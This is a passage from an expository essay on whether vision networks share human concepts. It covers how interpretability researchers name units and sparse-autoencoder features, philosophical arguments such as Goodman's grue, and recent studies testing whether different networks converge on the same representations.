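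The human and network "animal" dimensions matched well on their most typical pictures. But some pictures of animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on the network's. The network's dimension was also high for things that aren't animals, including cages, mesh and some natural objects. Its "string" dimension likewise included objects that aren't like string, perhaps because they are thin and curved.

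The three checks missed this because they began with the dimension's name or its strongest responses. A heatmap on a picture of a dog shows which part of the dog matters, but not that another animal would have scored close to zero. The generator searches for the highest possible value, so it never produces a cage with a lower one. Only the comparison with people started from pictures that should have scored high but didn't.

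The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the overall similarity between the network's and people's judgements was 0.55. No one would have discovered the cages from either number. Mahner and colleagues also found many cases where people and the network chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions.

VGG-16 may still recognise the animals that score low on this dimension, since other dimensions could identify them and the network was trained to name particular animals, not to group them. The human dimensions are also a statistical summary of people's choices, not a direct reading of their minds. But neither point justifies naming the dimension after animals. Anyone can see that a cage isn't an animal, so a dimension that responds to cages and misses some animals is at best correlated with animals.

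### Sparse autoencoders

A network can store features in overlapping sets of units, which is called superposition, and a single unit can then respond to several unrelated things. For example, cats might produce responses of 0.8 and 0.6 in two units, while cars produce 0.8 and −0.6. The first unit responds equally to both, so no single name fits it, but the two responses together distinguish cats from cars.

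A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the direction of each feature. It takes the activity in one layer and learns to rebuild it as

activity ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

with most of the strengths at or near zero for any one picture. There are usually more directions than units. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few directions, and nothing in it refers to human concepts. Each direction, usually called a feature, therefore still needs a name, and people usually find one by looking at the pictures or patches with the highest strengths. The old problem returns with cleaner material.

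One way to evaluate the features is to ask people about them. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of features and ordinary units and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. This measures how easily people find a name, and they would have named the "animal" dimension very easily. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further and treats a feature as a hypothesis that researchers should test with controlled experiments.

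Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from research on language models to score a feature's name by how well it predicts the feature's strength. They divided pictures into a 4 by 4 grid and had a vision-language model describe each square. A language model was given the descriptions for five of the ten pictures that activated a feature most, with the feature's strength in each square, and generated a name. It then used the name to predict the strengths in the other five top pictures and in five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

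The score fell from 0.35 to about zero when the researchers shuffled the descriptions, so it depends on what the squares show. They also gave 16 people a similar task for two features, which the people mostly recognised as "branches" and "water". The model's scores for 14 pictures correlated with people's at 0.62, but with so few pictures the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The model predicted both features better than people did (0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). People evidently found it easier to name a feature well than to predict it from the name.

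Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the original activity. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have good names. Some of the scores may be low because the descriptions leave out much of what a picture shows.

Five random pictures are also too few to catch many of the false names. The invented dog unit responds to about 10% of all photographs, so there is a 58% chance that none of five random ones activates it, and the name "dog" would then get a high score. A rare exception, such as cages for the "animal" dimension, would be even harder to catch.

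In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human annotations instead. They looked for features that are active on pictures with an annotated attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, and inactive on the rest. They allowed up to three features per attribute, because one feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies.

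A match like this could still come from something that merely accompanies striped bellies. So they used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time, for example changing a solid belly to a striped one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. They discarded failed edits by hand. If the names are right, the edit should switch on the features for "striped" and switch off those for "solid":

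score = average change in the added attribute's features − average change in the removed attribute's features

If the features for "striped" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2.

Klotz and colleagues ran the same tests on an untrained autoencoder and on random numbers. The researchers' editing score fell almost to zero for both, and their matching score fell clearly. A popular measure of whether a feature's top pictures resemble one another barely changed, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on another common measure. A high value on either of these common measures is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything.

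The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflicted. For one type of autoencoder trained on birds, the match with the annotations improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, it's easier to find one that correlates with striped bellies without responding to the stripes. Calling that feature a stripe detector is the same mistake as calling the unit that Cammarata studied a clock detector, and a person looking at the matched pictures would probably make it too.

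### When a human name is trustworthy

Calling a unit a dog detector implies that it responds when a dog is present and doesn't respond when a dog is absent. The pictures that activate the unit most test only part of the second claim, because they show only whether its strongest responses occur without a dog. Researchers should also collect pictures from the unit's whole range of responses and have people label them without knowing how the unit responded. Weighting the labels by the size of the response would show how much of the unit's activity comes from pictures without dogs.

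Researchers should also choose pictures that fit the unit's proposed name, rather than pictures that the unit responds to. If the name is "dog", a varied set of dogs, including hairless breeds and dogs in odd poses, would show whether the unit misses any. This test needs only ordinary human labels. A similar set of animals would have shown that Mahner and colleagues' "animal" dimension misses some animals, without any human similarity judgements.

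If the name passes both tests, the next step is to change one thing in the image at a time, as with a suspected shortcut, for example by removing the dog or adding fur without a dog. The procedure also needs a control, such as an untrained network or shuffled descriptions. If people or programs find equally good names in the control, the names aren't evidence of anything the network learned.

These tests would justify saying that the unit detects dogs in the kinds of picture tested, but not that the network uses it to recognise dogs. To show that, researchers have to switch the unit off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs, or trace the unit's weights into later layers, as they did for the curve detectors.

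Sometimes two descriptions of a unit fit every image tested so far. One unit in a slightly later layer of InceptionV1 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues call choosing between these descriptions a judgement call. Experiments can settle part of the question, since the unit would respond differently to a flat drawing of an arc and a tilted 3D circle if only one description were right.

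## What success on human labels shows about shared concepts

A network that labels new pictures of cats correctly seems to have learned what people mean by "cat". The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The network gives the same labels as people to pictures it hasn't trained on.
2. Only something that tracks the human concept of a cat could do that.
3. Therefore the network has the human concept of a cat.

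Researchers can measure whether the first premise is true, though wrong labels add some error. If it is true, the network has not merely memorised its training pictures. The second premise is much harder to defend.

### What two equal scores leave open

Two classifiers that each label 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly can disagree on as many as 1,000 of them, if their mistakes fall on different pictures. Either classifier might be using the same rule as people and making occasional mistakes, as people do, or using a different rule that usually gives the same answer.

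If the test pictures are a random sample from a larger source, the scores limit how much the two classifiers are likely to disagree on that source. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so each classifier is probably at least 94.6% accurate on the whole source, and the two probably disagree on at most about 11% of it. The scores don't limit their disagreement on other kinds of picture, even if both are 100%. For example, two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet got very different scores on the visual anagrams.

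### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour, "grue", and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies it to neural networks. Something is grue if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules imply different colours for emeralds after *t*.

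A classifier can detect "cogs", which are cats in colour photographs or dogs in black-and-white ones. If every training and test picture is in colour, it gets a perfect score for "cat". Adding black-and-white pictures would expose this rule, but not one that switches to dogs in drawings or in photographs taken at night. However many pictures researchers add, some rule will classify all of them correctly but misclassify a picture they haven't included.

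"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a time. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before *t*, green after it) would also have to mention a time to define "green", as grue before *t* and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things. Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, replied that people classify things this way because evolution shaped human perception to pick out similarities that helped our ancestors survive.

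A network has no such ancestry. Its design, training procedure and training pictures determine which of the possible rules it learns, and that rule may differ from the one a person would choose. For example, training ResNet-50 on stylised pictures changed its answers from mostly matching texture to mostly matching shape, although the category labels were the same.

The same doubt applies between two people, since each has seen a limited number of cats and past agreement can't prove that they will agree about the next animal. But there is much more evidence about people, who have similar eyes and brains, correct each other's words from childhood, and can ask each other about cases neither has met. On the pictures that Reznik and colleagues built to make networks disagree, people agreed with each other more often than networks agreed with people. This is a reason to be more confident about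 people than about networks, though it doesn't prove that people share a rule.

### Four things that sharing a concept could mean

The conclusion of the argument is also vague, because "has the concept" can mean several things:

- The network gives the same answers as people on ordinary cases, such as clear photographs of pet cats.
- It gives the same answers on unusual cases, such as a hairless cat or a cat with elephant skin.
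- It gives its answers on the same grounds, using the cues that people use and giving them similar weight.
- The answer plays the same role in further inference. Someone who sees a cat expects it to be warm, to have been a kitten once and to avoid the neighbour's dog.

A high test score is direct evidence only that a network agrees with people on ordinary cases. Agreement on unusual cases is better evidence that they label images on the same basis, but it is not conclusive, because different cues may still lead to the same answer.

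In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben distinguishes several kinds of cue a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the shapes that define the two categories, or probable signs that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a reliable cue that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters, or an accident of the dataset, such as the background. Freiesleben thinks networks use all of these. They can't rely on accidents alone, because researchers routinely reuse part of a trained network for a new task, and accidents of one dataset wouldn't help with another.

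Freiesleben describes a test that Kim and colleagues developed to check whether a network uses a particular human concept. They collect pictures that do and don't show the concept, and find the direction in the network's activity that separates the two groups. They then shift the activity for other pictures along that direction and see whether the network's answers change. They found that one network used colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may stand for orange instead. The test also can't find concepts that people lack, because people have to supply the examples.

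Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds when the concept applies, and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's answers. Single units mostly fail the second requirement. In a follow-up to Network Dissection, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected categories by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. These results are weak evidence that a network lacks the concept. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane", so the others may have made up for a missing one, and a concept could be spread over many units that match no concept individually.

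Freiesleben also stresses the relative importance of cues. Even if a panda's fur has been altered so that a network detects gibbon fur, the panda's shape should outweigh it. A network that relies on the fur instead may detect everything a person would but classify the image on different grounds.

Ordinary classifiers produce a score for "tabby" but don't use it to infer anything else about the animal. Freiesleben cites another philosopher, Boge, who holds that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in certain contexts but lack their meaning and their relations to other concepts. That seems a fair description of a cat category in a network trained on ImageNet. A vision-language model can also state that a cat was once a kitten, but it may have learned this from text, so the statement isn't evidence that it recognises cats in pictures on the same basis as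 people do.

### Fair conditions for a comparison

A system can have a concept and still give a wrong answer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance), a distinction borrowed from linguistics and developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation.

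Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. Researchers have given machines human limits by putting a blurring layer, modelled on the eye, in front of their networks, and have given people machine limits by making them choose from a network's list of labels. A person may not even receive the same image as the network, because a perturbation can be too small to change any value that an ordinary screen displays.

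An experiment with small pieces of pictures illustrates the third way. Ullman and colleagues found that people could recognise an object from a small piece until the piece shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects differently. But the researchers had chosen the pieces through tests on people. When Funke and colleagues used pieces chosen through tests on a network, the network's accuracy collapsed too. People and networks still needed different pieces, a difference that Firestone considers less significant but that matters a good deal to whether they recognise objects on the same grounds.

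A fair comparison can also confirm that people and networks differ. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and none did more than slightly better than chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network wasn't significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers can explain this gap, and ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone limits the conclusion to these networks, and later designs would need a new test.

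The distinction is weaker when Firestone applies it to texture. Training on stylised images gave networks a shape bias, and Firestone argues from this that the original networks could have classified by shape but their training never demanded it. The finding shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, not that the original networks already could. By Firestone's own standard, an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks the competence, even though lessons would supply it. Cutler and colleagues provide better evidence of hidden competence, because they retrained only the last layer and left the earlier responses to shape unchanged.

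Critics can make the opposite mistake of judging networks against an inflated picture of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls anthropofabulation. A network that confuses two breeds of terrier may still share the ordinary human concept of a dog, since most people confuse them too.

### Real patterns and artefacts

A rule may be good even if it doesn't match how people see. As Buckner points out, Quine's argument gives people a practical reason to trust the similarities they notice. It doesn't show that other similarities would predict less well, and Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the felt sense of similarity. Non-robust features predict labels even though people can't see them, so networks may have found a useful starting point that evolution missed.

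However, a pattern that isn't noise needn't be a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner's third possibility is an artefact, a by-product of how a device or program processes its input. A viewer can use a lens flare to work out where the light source was, but there was no bright ring in the scene. Similarly, when a program rebuilds a sudden step in a signal from a limited number of smooth waves, the result overshoots by about 9% of the step's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not much lower, so it accurately marks the step's position but still gives the wrong height.

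Buckner counters that there may be real patterns people can't perceive. Many animals have an extra kind of colour receptor, and a bird's plumage that looks drab to people may look striking to other birds. The difference is real, and it could explain which other birds it attracts.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could work out which design choices produce which features, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that appeared in early computer-generated images. They could look for the same feature with many different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to turn up in all of them. Or they could test whether changing the feature changes anything else. Buckner recalls a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged pattern in the visual field. Treating the aura would not have changed the forest,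 even though the aura predicted it perfectly.

Later experiments have partly carried out the comparison across methods, and found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels. These features may therefore partly be artefacts of label training. Checking whether a change to the feature changes the object is a less reliable test of whether the feature is real. Altering a faint pattern in a photograph doesn't affect the cat, but fur is a real property of cats, and a shaved cat is still a cat. Buckner accepts that requiring the object to change may be too strong.

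### Do capable networks converge?

If very different networks learn the same features, the choice among grue-like rules may be less arbitrary than it looks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text.

One way to compare two networks is to find each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to each network's internal responses and calculate the overlap. If three of the ten are the same, that picture scores 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks also agreed more with each other. When vision models were given pictures and language models were given their captions, the better language models agreed more with the vision models.

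Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also show that, in an idealised world, certain networks would learn the same similarities from any kind of data:

similarity = log [P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + constant

If cats appear in 10% of scenes, sofas in 20% and both in 6%, they occur together three times as often as expected by chance, and their similarity is log 3, or about 1.1, plus the constant. The ratio is the same whether the network learns from pictures or words, provided both record every event without losing information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions lose a great deal of information, and that the best agreement between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1. They note that developers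 often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Several papers in 2026 tested the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is nothing to find. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They therefore shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and rescaled each score:

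calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The threshold is a score that shuffled pairs rarely exceed, and any score below it counts as zero. With an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.20. Calibration lowered the correlation with language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

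The shared neighbours may also be less informative than they seem. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and agreement on nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The two models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement in the larger collections, and that result matters more for image classifiers than the comparison with text.

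Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because they apply tests of different strength. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million pictures than among 1,024, so a test on the larger collection requires finer agreement. They also found that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the trend with size kept its direction. Convergence on the overall arrangement therefore remains an open question.

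Convergence among networks is relevant to human concepts only if people share what the networks converge on. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* provides some evidence that they do. Networks with more of the dimensions that recur across models also predicted human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.76, and training nine models further on human similarity judgements made their dimensions more widely shared. These results support a common core of broad groupings, but they don't show that networks and people group images on the same basis. Many networks could group cats together using local shape while people use the whole outline.

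### Mistaken or only different

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue that even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't show what either one represents. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Correlations can't show which description is correct, because both fit every case when the state occurs.

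In one family of theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that function depends on how the state came about and how the rest of the system uses it. Evolution can supply the function, and so can learning in Nicholas Shea's version, which Landau and Keren favour. By this standard, a classifier that labels a perturbed bird "cat" is mistaken, because training shaped its answers to match the labels people give. But the network is also correct when it matches ImageNet's odd labels, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, because its function in training was to predict the labels, which don't always match the concept their makers had in mind.

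Whether a network makes a mistake by relying on a regularity that people can't see also depends on the category. Some philosophers believe in natural kinds, categories that exist independently of human goals, such as the chemical elements. Other categories are conventions, so the correct label depends only on how people use the word. A network might separate "dough" from "bagel" by a faint sign that the yeast has died. That difference is real, and perhaps more interesting than the one bakers use, but if everyone agrees that an object is a bagel and the network labels it "dough", the label is wrong.

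People can be wrong about categories that nature fixes, such as species. If a network tells two species of snake apart by a pattern in the scales that no expert has noticed, and genetic tests support it, the experts should change their labels. The network uses different evidence from the experts, but it may track the species better than they do. "Dog" is still the wrong answer for a perturbed photograph of a cat, because the animal photographed is a cat. The faint pattern that leads the network to answer "dog" may be a good cue in ordinary photographs. The network errs when it lets that pattern outweigh everything else after someone has tampered with it.

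A picture of a cat with elephant skin is a different case, because there was no such animal to photograph. Buckner observes that artificial pictures often have no true label beyond what people see in them. People overwhelmingly call this one a cat, so a network that labels it "elephant" departs from human usage, but no fact about animals shows that the label is wrong.

Conventional categories don't have to be visible. Race in medical records is a social category, and the correct label is whatever the patient reported. A network can predict that label correctly from an X-ray by relying on traces of the body, the machine or the hospital that aren't part of what anyone means by "race".
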